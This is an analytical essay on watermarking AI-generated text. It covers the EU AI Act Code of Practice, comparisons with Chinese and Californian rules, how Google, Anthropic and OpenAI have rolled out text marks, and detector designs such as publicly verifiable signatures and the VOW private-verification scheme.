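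Under the Code, text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. The psychology passage, at exactly 200, is just long enough for the rule to apply. If the authorities accept the Code's approach, a chat answer one token shorter could lawfully have no mark of any kind. Many product reviews, social media posts and text messages are that short. Puccetti sees only limited problems above 30 to 50 words, but OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of marked 200-token passages, so the Code's limit looks closer to what detectors can do. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

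In practice, many shorter answers will carry a watermark anyway, but it will be too faint to detect reliably. The software picks each word before the answer's length is known, so it can't easily wait until token 200 to start watermarking.

The Code also has rules for detectors:

- **Price:** Detection is free, except that a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of texts. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups never pay.
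- **Access:** The public normally gets access, but a company may restrict its detector for watermarks in plain text to verified experts until the technology improves.
- **Privacy:** The company must delete a submitted text as soon as the test is over.
- **Records:** Users can download a signed result with the time, the detector's identity and a digital fingerprint of the text.
- **Old marks:** A company that replaces its detector must still be able to find its earlier marks. If it closes down, it must give the detector to the authorities.

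A student in a disciplinary hearing could use the signed result to check that the university had tested the right version of the essay. But the result doesn't have to include a score or a false positive rate.

Bontcheva and colleagues require "low error rates" but set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, which is the most important omission. Companies must test their marks against word substitution, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and deliberate attacks, but until recognised benchmarks exist, each company uses its own. If OpenAI's mark is found in 17% of passages after a quarter of the words have changed, nobody can yet say whether that is robust enough. It may well be, because no company has to do more than is technically feasible.

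Outsiders will also find it hard to judge compliance. During drafting, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) proposed that signatories publish summaries of their test results. The final Code requires them only to show their compliance documents to the authorities on request.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, and that 103 of them had signed the part for providers. Its list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta signed although it had refused in 2025 to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose models. Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list, but they have the same legal duty for any system they offer in the EU.

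### Five methods and four criteria

In its guidelines, the European Commission defines the Act's four criteria as follows:

- **Effective:** the detector finds the provider's marks and lets people tell its AI text from other content.
- **Reliable:** the detector is accurate on unaltered text of every kind the system produces.
- **Robust:** the detector stays accurate after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.
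- **Interoperable:** people can detect AI text whichever provider's technique marked it.

Puccetti graded five methods for the Commission before these definitions were final, on scales of one to five. The table shows the grades for accuracy, dependence on length and resistance to editing.

| Method | Accuracy | Dependence on length | Editing that lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the word choices | Very high | Mild | A moderate share of the words |
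| Mark in the model's weights | High | Moderate | A moderate share of the words |
| Signed record in the file | Near-perfect | None | Any change |
| Provider's log | Very high | Mild | A large share, but under half |
| Classifier | High | Moderate | A moderate share of the words |

Puccetti based these grades on published research, and the watermark's grade for resistance to editing now looks too high. OpenAI's detector misses about a third of passages when synonyms replace one word in ten. That result is closer to the next grade down, which is for methods that fail after changes to only a few words.

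None of the five methods met every criterion. None could be interoperable unless providers agreed on common arrangements, because a better algorithm can't let one company's detector use another company's key.

Puccetti also classified the problems differently from the final rules. The study treats resistance to forgery as part of reliability, so a watermark that survives when someone changes "safe" to "harmful" is robust but unreliable. In the rules, Bontcheva and colleagues put resistance to both editing and forgery under robustness. A company's system must still detect the mark after someone substitutes a few words, and it must also be tested on whether it can reveal that someone changed the text to misrepresent its origin. A single watermark can hardly do both. Cocktail, which combines a durable signal with a fragile one, tries to, but no large provider has announced a similar design.

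Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, had already tried to make the criteria measurable by matching them with existing tests of whether a detector finds the mark, whether the mark survives changes and whether the model still writes well. The detection tests measure false positives, false negatives and the number of tokens needed. Souverain points out that balancing the two kinds of error is partly a moral choice, because someone has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable in return for catching more AI text. The Code leaves that choice to each company.

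Text quality is a useful addition to the Act's four criteria. The Code requires only that people can't perceive the watermark, so a provider could improve its detection rate with a stronger green-list bonus and accept slightly worse writing, as long as readers didn't notice.

Souverain also found that no existing watermark met all four criteria, and that researchers had hardly considered interoperability. Souverain recommends more research on marks built into the model itself, but Puccetti rates such marks as weaker than watermarks added during sampling and recommends them mainly for open-weight models. For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, Puccetti's advice seems better for now.

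### How to find the right detector

A reader who wants to check the psychology passage doesn't know which company's detector to use. Puccetti proposes a central verifier, a public website run by a trusted authority. It would first look for a signed record and, if it found none, pass the text to the participating providers. They would run their own detectors, so they could keep their keys and methods secret.

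Some participants in a workshop for the study thought that a single verifier would demand too much of providers, so Puccetti also describes a decentralised version. In this version, an authority approves several organisations to run verifiers, each with its own standards. Providers would find this easier to join, but a reader might have to try more than one verifier, because each might cover only some providers.

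Under the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a standard way to send texts to one another's detectors, a shared detector, a public "signpost" in the text that shows which detector to use, or any equally effective method.

The first two options resemble Puccetti's verifiers and have the same problem with false positives. If each of the 103 signatories in the provider section had its own text detector with a 1% false positive rate, an unmarked passage would have a 64% chance of at least one false match. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's detector would find only about 29% of marked 200-token passages at that rate. The real number of detectors will be much smaller, since many signatories build on a larger company's model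 or don't generate text.

A signpost, such as a second, public watermark that names the provider, would avoid most of this loss because the reader would run only the detector it names. Suppose 1% of unmarked passages seem to contain a signpost, and the named detector also has a 1% false positive rate. If the two errors are independent, both tests would wrongly flag only one unmarked passage in 10,000.

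But the reader would also have to find both marks. If each had an 80% chance of being found, independently of the other, the reader would find both only 64% of the time. The Code requires that a signpost not weaken other watermarks. That may be hard in a 200-token passage, where the signpost would compete with the main watermark for a limited choice of words. The Code also requires safeguards against misuse. Since anyone can read the signpost, a forger could learn to imitate it, and someone hiding a text's origin could learn to remove it.

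### A proofread email

If someone writes an email and asks Claude to correct the grammar, the law doesn't require a mark, because this is standard editing. The sender doesn't have to label the email either, since the European Commission doesn't count private correspondence as published. Anthropic's software still watermarks everything Claude writes, including the corrected email.

The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) presents the contrast in its title as a conflict between the rule and how Anthropic complies with it, but then explains that the email will probably have no detectable mark because Claude changes so few of the words.

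In the earlier green-list example, if Claude freely chooses 10 of the 200 tokens and 65% of those are green, the expected z-score is only 0.2. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would flag such an email about 1.7% of the time, compared with 1% for an email written without a model. If Claude reworded half of the email, the rate would be about 42%. With that much rewording, the style would probably have changed, and the law might well require the mark.

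Translation is a much better example of the mismatch. The Commission lists it among the exempt edits, but at the same strength the detector would flag about 97% of translated 200-token emails.

Marking exempt text doesn't break the law, because the exemption lifts the duty to mark without forbidding marks. Anthropic could try to switch the watermark off for exempt requests, but its software would have to identify which requests qualify. Someone could paste in a few rough notes, call the task proofreading and get a finished, unmarked essay. Marking everything is simpler and harder to abuse, but it also puts a watermark in the text of people who only wanted a translation.

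### An article that an editor has approved

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule doesn't cover novels, ordinary advertising, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

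If a local newspaper has ChatGPT write an article about a town council decision and publishes it without anyone reading it first, the article needs a visible label. Bontcheva and colleagues provide a free icon with the letters "AI", which can go near the headline. In user tests, readers found versions with an added word such as "modified" clearer than the letters alone. Puccetti had suggested a banner, like those for cookies, asking readers whether they wanted to see AI text, but participants in the study's workshop warned that such banners can be difficult for people with certain disabilities.

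If an editor reviews the article, the newspaper can leave the label off. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the article's substance, at least by checking the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is having a second AI system review the article while a person glances at it. The newspaper must also make public who is responsible for the article. If someone has a model rewrite part of the article after the editor approves it, the exemption no longer applies.

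The editor's approval does not change OpenAI's duty, so the article should still carry the hidden watermark. A researcher with access to the detector may find the watermark and suspect the newspaper of concealing something, even though the newspaper has followed the rules. This is better described as two duties with different purposes than as a contradiction, as The Next Web calls it. The watermark records where the words came from, while the label is mainly meant to warn readers about text for which no editor has taken responsibility.

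That purpose fits poorly with the Code, in which Bontcheva and colleagues explain that a label indicates a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. An editor's review can make an article more trustworthy but doesn't change who or what wrote it, so the exemption makes sense only if the label is partly about trust.

The two duties also treat translation differently. A provider doesn't have to mark a machine translation. But the European Commission lists a translated article as an example of text that needs no label because a person has reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need one.

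A watermark can help an authority enforce the labelling rule, but only as a lead. A watermark match in an unlabelled article gives the authority a reason to ask who reviewed it. The newspaper may have little evidence of that review, because the Code requires a general description of its review process and explicitly doesn't require a record for each article. The authority might then have to question the editor about the article's facts and how anyone checked them.

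### China and California

China's rules rely much more on visible labels. Under its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, services such as chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice or symbol to the text they generate. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks in the content but don't require them. Someone can remove the hidden label by copying the text out of its file, and the visible one by deleting a line of text, although the rules forbid malicious removal.

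Chinese platforms, unlike European ones, must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell readers whether content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks, because a platform that merely passes on other people's content isn't a deployer.

Chinese users can ask for text without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves. The provider must then keep a record, for at least six months, of who received it. The record makes it easier to find people who misuse unlabelled text, but also to find dissidents. The EU's rules separate marking text from identifying users much more clearly.

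California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but leaves out text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden information about its origin in that content and offer a free public detector. Lawmakers postponed the start to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's rules start.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label on text | Some public-interest text without editorial review | Yes, for chatbots and writing tools | No |
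| Hidden mark in text | Yes, usually a watermark | Yes, in file metadata | No |
| Public detector for text | Yes, but companies may limit access to experts | Not required | No |
| Platforms must check for marks in text | No | Yes | No |

California's law leaves out text, which avoids the weakest of the marking technologies and the false accusations that might follow from it. But a company can therefore comply without marking any AI-generated essays, news articles or scam messages.

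### Origin is a poor guide to harm

None of these marks shows whether a text is true. If ChatGPT wrote that a treatment was safe for teenagers, a match would be just as strong if the claim were false. A person could also write the same false claim without any mark.

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 health articles, 1,000 of them with a detectable watermark, and 5% of each group are false. If it removed every marked article, it would delete 950 accurate articles and 50 false ones, and leave up 450 false unmarked ones. Even if marked articles were three times as likely to be false as unmarked ones, it would delete 850 accurate articles and 150 false ones.

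The European Commission states that a mark or label shouldn't influence a decision about whether content is illegal. Platforms have to apply the law on defamation, fraud or copyright whether or not the content is marked. For example, a defamatory article is still defamatory if its publisher discloses that a model wrote it, and a detected watermark is no reason to suspect a lawful article.

Marks can still help with harms that depend on scale. The Commission expects very large platforms to use marks when assessing risks such as election disinformation. If hundreds of accounts claiming to belong to ordinary voters post marked text, the platform has reason to look for a coordinated campaign. Each post may be too short to test alone, but posts marked with the same key can be tested together. With a watermark as strong as the one in the green-list example, the expected z-score is 2.1 for one 50-token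 post and 9.5 for 20 such posts together. The platform would have to choose the accounts on other grounds first, because selecting the highest-scoring posts would produce a high combined score by chance.

A campaign's organisers can avoid watermarking by running an open-weight model without it. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so a business that offers a chatbot built on such a model must mark its text. The duty is much harder to enforce against people who run the model themselves, because their text has no mark that an authority could use to trace it to them.

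WITNESS proposed that an open model's developer add a mark during training, that anyone who adapts the model preserve the mark where possible, and that websites hosting models make sure the ones they distribute have a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues adopted only part of this, encouraging but not requiring developers to build in watermarks. California has gone further for images, video and audio. From January 2027, websites may not knowingly offer downloads of models that don't add the required information to their output.

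Extending such a rule to text would probably reduce unmarked text from people who never change the default settings. It would do much less against an organised campaign, which could keep using models that people have already downloaded.

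## Choosing where to switch the mark on and who may use the detector

EU law requires providers to mark the text they generate for people in Europe and to make the mark detectable. Providers can still decide whether to mark text for people elsewhere and who may use the detector. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have made different choices, which affect how much anyone can learn by testing a passage of unknown origin.

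### Three rollouts

Google moved first. In May 2024, two years before the law applied, it announced that it would automatically mark text from the Gemini app and website (Axios, *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text*, 2024). It doesn't publish when each model in its API began to carry a mark, so businesses that build on Gemini can't look this up. In July 2026, Google's head of EU affairs announced that the company was joining the Code (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, 2026). A few weeks later, The Next Web reported that Google had not yet shipped text marking for the European rules.

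Anthropic marks text from its new models worldwide, in every Claude product and through the API, and customers can't opt out. It told reporters that it had no durable way to limit the mark by region. That is believable, because Anthropic can't easily know where the reader is. An American company, for example, may use Claude to answer a customer in Berlin.

Anthropic added text marks to older Claude models later, as the grace period ran out. On 10 November, it did not yet list them for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. By 3 December, it listed them for all 19 models in its table, although six may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes certain sampling settings.

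OpenAI chose the narrowest rollout. In October it announced that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. It decided against a global default, and Rijo reports that this decision would leave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". API customers in any country can switch the mark on for some models. OpenAI didn't name those models or say which users were eligible. A month after the announcement, the Japanese company Timewell (2026) could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

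| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text marked | Gemini app and website; no list of API models | All 19 listed models | ChatGPT, Codex and some API models |
| Region | No regional limit announced | Worldwide | EU for ChatGPT and Codex; worldwide for the API |
| Default | On | On, with no opt-out | On in ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; off in the API |
| Who can test text | No public tool | Eligible organisations and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
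| Published error rates for text in live products | None | None | Detection rates at a 1% false positive target |

OpenAI's regional limit weakens its detector even inside the EU, because text crosses borders. Suppose only a quarter of the ChatGPT passages on a French website come from accounts whose output is marked. A detector that finds 80% of marked passages would find only 20% of all the ChatGPT passages. A human-written passage would be only 1.24 times as likely to test negative as a ChatGPT passage, compared with about five times as likely if OpenAI marked everything.

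### Fear of losing customers

OpenAI had reason to expect that a mark would lose it business. In its 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival didn't (Willison, 2024, *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*). The four-to-one support for a detection tool came from a separate survey of people worldwide, so the tool's supporters were not necessarily OpenAI's customers.

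But the 30% is a stated intention, and people often tell a survey that they will leave a service and then stay. "Less" could also mean anything from writing one essay elsewhere to cancelling a subscription.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was holding back its text detector because it was easy to evade and could stigmatize people writing in a second language. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* described the people who might be hurt as users OpenAI wanted to attract, so an outsider can't tell whether ethical or commercial concerns mattered more.

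Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of users would cut their use by a third if a company marked its text, and that revenue would fall in proportion, by 10%. If Europe provides a fifth of the company's revenue, marking text only there would cost 2% of worldwide revenue, while marking it everywhere would cost 10%. The maximum fine for a large company that ignores the EU rule is 3% of worldwide turnover, so on these numbers the company would mark text only in Europe. The European loss should be below 2%, because the survey asked about a rival that doesn't mark its text, and rivals in Europe have the same duty to do so.

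Anthropic took the larger commercial risk, and complaints came quickly. The investor Bill Gurley objected that if only Anthropic could read the mark, the company would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, worried about a digital trail attached to private thoughts. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, describes serious pushback from small businesses and on Reddit, and says fiction writers feared that a mark would ruin their reputations. Guillaume Meyer, a developer, disliked how Anthropic had applied the mark, so he released a tool that he said could remove it.

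Others defended it. The developer Donn Felker argued that marks would help companies avoid training models on their own output, and Aadit Sheth of The Narrative Company thought readers should be able to tell whether words reflected a person's thinking.

All of this evidence concerns what people said, and none of it counts cancelled subscriptions. Google's experience is a reason to doubt that the anger led to large losses. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out that Google already seemed to be doing something similar with Gemini, and Edwards finds it strange that Google's mark drew no comparable reaction. The reactions may have differed because Anthropic warned users that even proofread text might carry the mark and promised a detector, so they could picture how they might be caught. Gemini's users had no public text detector to worry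 about.

OpenAI is best placed to replace these impressions with measurements. It could compare ChatGPT use inside and outside the EU before and after the rollout, although this would measure the effect of a mark where rivals also have to mark their text. The share of API customers who switch the mark on would also be informative, because the choice is theirs.

### Whether incentives explain the delay

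Liu and colleagues argue that text watermarks spread slowly because the incentives of providers, platforms and users conflict. A provider that marks text risks losing customers to rivals, while much of the benefit goes to schools and readers. Someone must also control the detector, and attribution raises further problems. They first made this argument in October 2025, before the European duty began, so the 2026 rollouts are a fair test of it.

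OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument closely. It had a working method by August 2024 but released nothing for two years, and then marked text by default only where the law required it. Anthropic also presented its mark as a way to comply with the AI Act and said that "other labs are taking similar steps", so its customers could hardly avoid watermarks in Europe by moving to another large provider.

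Anthropic's choice to mark text outside Europe is harder to explain, since the law didn't require it and rivals there could offer unmarked text. Running two versions may have cost more than the business it expected to lose. Google's choice is harder still to explain, because it adopted a text mark in 2024 with no legal duty to do so. It may have wanted to keep Gemini's text out of its own training data, a use that Liu and colleagues consider promising. Customers also have little reason to leave over a mark that they can't see and outsiders can't test.

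In two narrower settings, the people who choose to use the mark also benefit from it, as Liu and colleagues recommend. OpenAI lets API customers decide whether a watermark helps them meet their own transparency duties, which is close to what the paper calls user-controlled provenance. ICML's organisers adopted hidden instructions because they wanted the evidence, though no law required it.

Platforms still have little reason to show readers what a watermark reveals. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a POLITICO article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. Telling them would therefore reduce the attention from which platforms earn money. Edwards cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 which found that no major platform had started filtering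 content by watermark.

The law has therefore dealt with much of the competitive risk inside Europe, but control of the detector is still disputed. On 2 December, the day the grace period ended, Byrne reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had generated a text.

### Opening the detector

Google and OpenAI both let the public test images and audio but restrict or withhold tests of text. Since 6 October, anyone who signs in to Google's SynthID Detector has been able to check an image, video or sound file for marks added by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Journalists and media professionals tested the portal first, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. It took more than a year to open to everyone, so a text detector that now serves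 only experts could still become public later.

Detection is much more reliable for images than for text. Google researchers reported that a version of their image mark reached a 99.72% detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, even under the worst alterations they tested. OpenAI's text detector finds about 80% of unedited 200-token psychology passages at a 1% false positive rate. This difference is some evidence that text detectors stay closed because of technical limits and not only to protect customers. But users may also object less to a mark in a picture than to one in their own prose.

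OpenAI's stated reason is "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Google says people make a million requests a day to check media for its marks. If a public text detector received as many, and 90% of the texts were unmarked, a 1% false positive rate would produce 9,000 false matches a day. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to 900, but the detector would miss many more marked passages.

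Restricting access to the detector reduces the number of false matches, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate. It also means the first people to see those matches should understand the error rate. This is a reasonable case for starting with experts, provided the company publishes that rate. Anthropic also restricts access to its detector but hasn't published an error rate.

An open detector would also help people who want to remove or forge a mark. Someone who has replaced one word in ten can't tell whether the mark has survived unless they can test the passage. But keeping the detector private gives only modest protection, because someone who has another model rewrite the whole text can be fairly confident the mark is gone even without a detector.

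Forgery is a better reason for caution. *VOW* tested three green-list detectors and found that someone without the key could use exact feedback from each detector to assemble a text that the detector then classified as marked.

Google's portal limits this kind of probing for images and other media. It sets a daily limit, forbids automated bulk checks and reports only whether it found a mark, or which segments of a recording contain one. It also keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. The same limits would slow a text forger, though someone with many accounts might get round them. They would also inconvenience a teacher with 120 essays to check, and a student facing an accusation would need more than a yes-or-no result.

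Closed detectors have a different drawback. People who can't use them have to trust those who can. In August, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would release a free detection API for anyone to check a text. In early December, the detector was still in private preview, and regulators, police, the media, schools, researchers and civil society groups in the EU could apply for access. Anthropic had also changed its description of the business customers with access from "enterprises" to "select enterprises". A school with access can test a student's essay, but the student can't run the same test, and neither can a novelist whose readers suspect that Claude wrote the book.

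Ball complains that the law's promise of clear information is being met only formally, because most people can't use the detectors. Even an organisation with the right credentials has to know where to apply. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own key. A reader who correctly guessed the model would still have 100 detectors to try, and would need separate approval for each one if they were all closed.

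### Marks that anyone can check

A provider can't safely publish an ordinary watermark key, because forgers could use it to create the mark. *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using two keys. The provider keeps a private key for creating the mark and publishes another that can only check for it.

Proponents give three reasons for letting people run the detector without going through the company that made it. People may not want to send a text to that company, and running a detector for everyone costs money. A company accused in court of generating a harmful text also shouldn't be the one to report whether the text carries its mark.

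Their method hides a digital signature in the words:

1. The model writes a short opening of about ten tokens in the normal way.
2. The software uses the private key to sign that opening, which produces a string of 768 bits.
3. For each bit, the model writes another block of about ten tokens. The software puts the block through a public hash that returns 0 or 1. If the result doesn't match the bit, it discards the block and the model tries again.
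4. To check the text, anyone can hash the blocks, read off the bits and use the public key to test whether they form a valid signature of the opening.

About half of all blocks match at the first attempt, so the model writes each block about twice on average. The signature's bits look random to anyone without the public key, so choosing blocks to match them doesn't favour particular wording overall.

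False positives are so unlikely that they can be ignored. A journalist could try the public keys of 100 providers without correcting for multiple tests, and nobody would have to trust a provider to report the result.

The main cost is length. By the paper's formula, one opening and its signature take

10 + 10 × 768 = 7,690 tokens

or nearly 5,800 words. *VOW* gives a lower figure for designs of this kind, often hundreds of tokens, but even that is more than many chatbot answers contain. The psychology passage has only 200.

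The signature also breaks easily. If someone replaces a token in one of the later blocks, the hash has a 50% chance of changing, and a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid. After ten replacements in ten different blocks, the signature has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. Adding or deleting a token shifts all the blocks after it. A very long document can contain several signatures, and only one has to survive, but ordinary editing would destroy most of them.

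Public checking also makes removal easier, because anyone can test an edited text on their own computer as often as they like. The signature covers only the ten-token opening, so a valid one proves that the provider signed those tokens but is weaker evidence about the rest of the text. Fairoze and colleagues' method is therefore much better at preventing false accusations against human writers than at keeping a mark in place.

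### Testing a text without showing it

*VOW* describes a detector for which the provider keeps the only key but never sees the text. It is mainly useful to organisations that want to check their own confidential documents. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a model wrote a report that contains a patient's diagnosis. With an ordinary detector, the hospital would have to send the report to the provider and trust the answer.

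VOW uses a green-list watermark. Before marking any text, the provider publishes a signed record that fixes the exact statistical test and commits the provider to one key. The hospital then lists every token in the report with the few tokens before it. It needs to know which of these combinations are green, and only the provider's key can determine that.

The hospital converts each combination into a number, H, and raises it to a secret random power, r. The provider sees only the result, raises it to the power of its key, k, and sends it back. The hospital can then undo its own step:

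((H^r)^k)^(1/r) = H^k

The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which the provider can't feasibly recover H and the hospital can't feasibly recover k. The hospital uses H^k to work out whether the combination is green. The provider also sends a proof that it used the key it had committed to, and the hospital rejects the answers if the proof fails.

The hospital counts the green tokens and runs the test itself. The provider learns how many combinations the hospital checked, but nothing else about the report. The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a false answer as true. In a later dispute, the hospital can give the report and the saved exchange to a reviewer, who can repeat the calculation without the provider's help.

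VOW provides this privacy without needing long texts. At a target false positive rate of one in 100,000, it detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. This result can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 80% at a 1% false positive rate, because the two tests used different models and texts. VOW's green list also changes the probabilities of words, which OpenAI's mark avoids when averaged over keys. The same exchange could in principle supply the bits for Claude's tournament, since those also depend only on a key and a few tokens.

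The proof shows the hospital that the provider used the right key in the test, but not that the provider marked all the text it promised to mark or kept the key secret. An auditor could check the marking by collecting many of the model's answers and testing them. Paraphrasing is as much of a problem here as it is for other watermarks.

Hiding the text also makes abuse harder to spot. A provider that sees every submission might notice someone testing hundreds of slightly different versions of one paragraph. With VOW, a forger's requests look like the hospital's, and the answers give the colour of every token instead of a single yes or no. The provider could allow only organisations it trusts and limit how many combinations each one checks. The hospital would no longer have to rely on the provider's honesty, but the student and the novelist still couldn't run the test.
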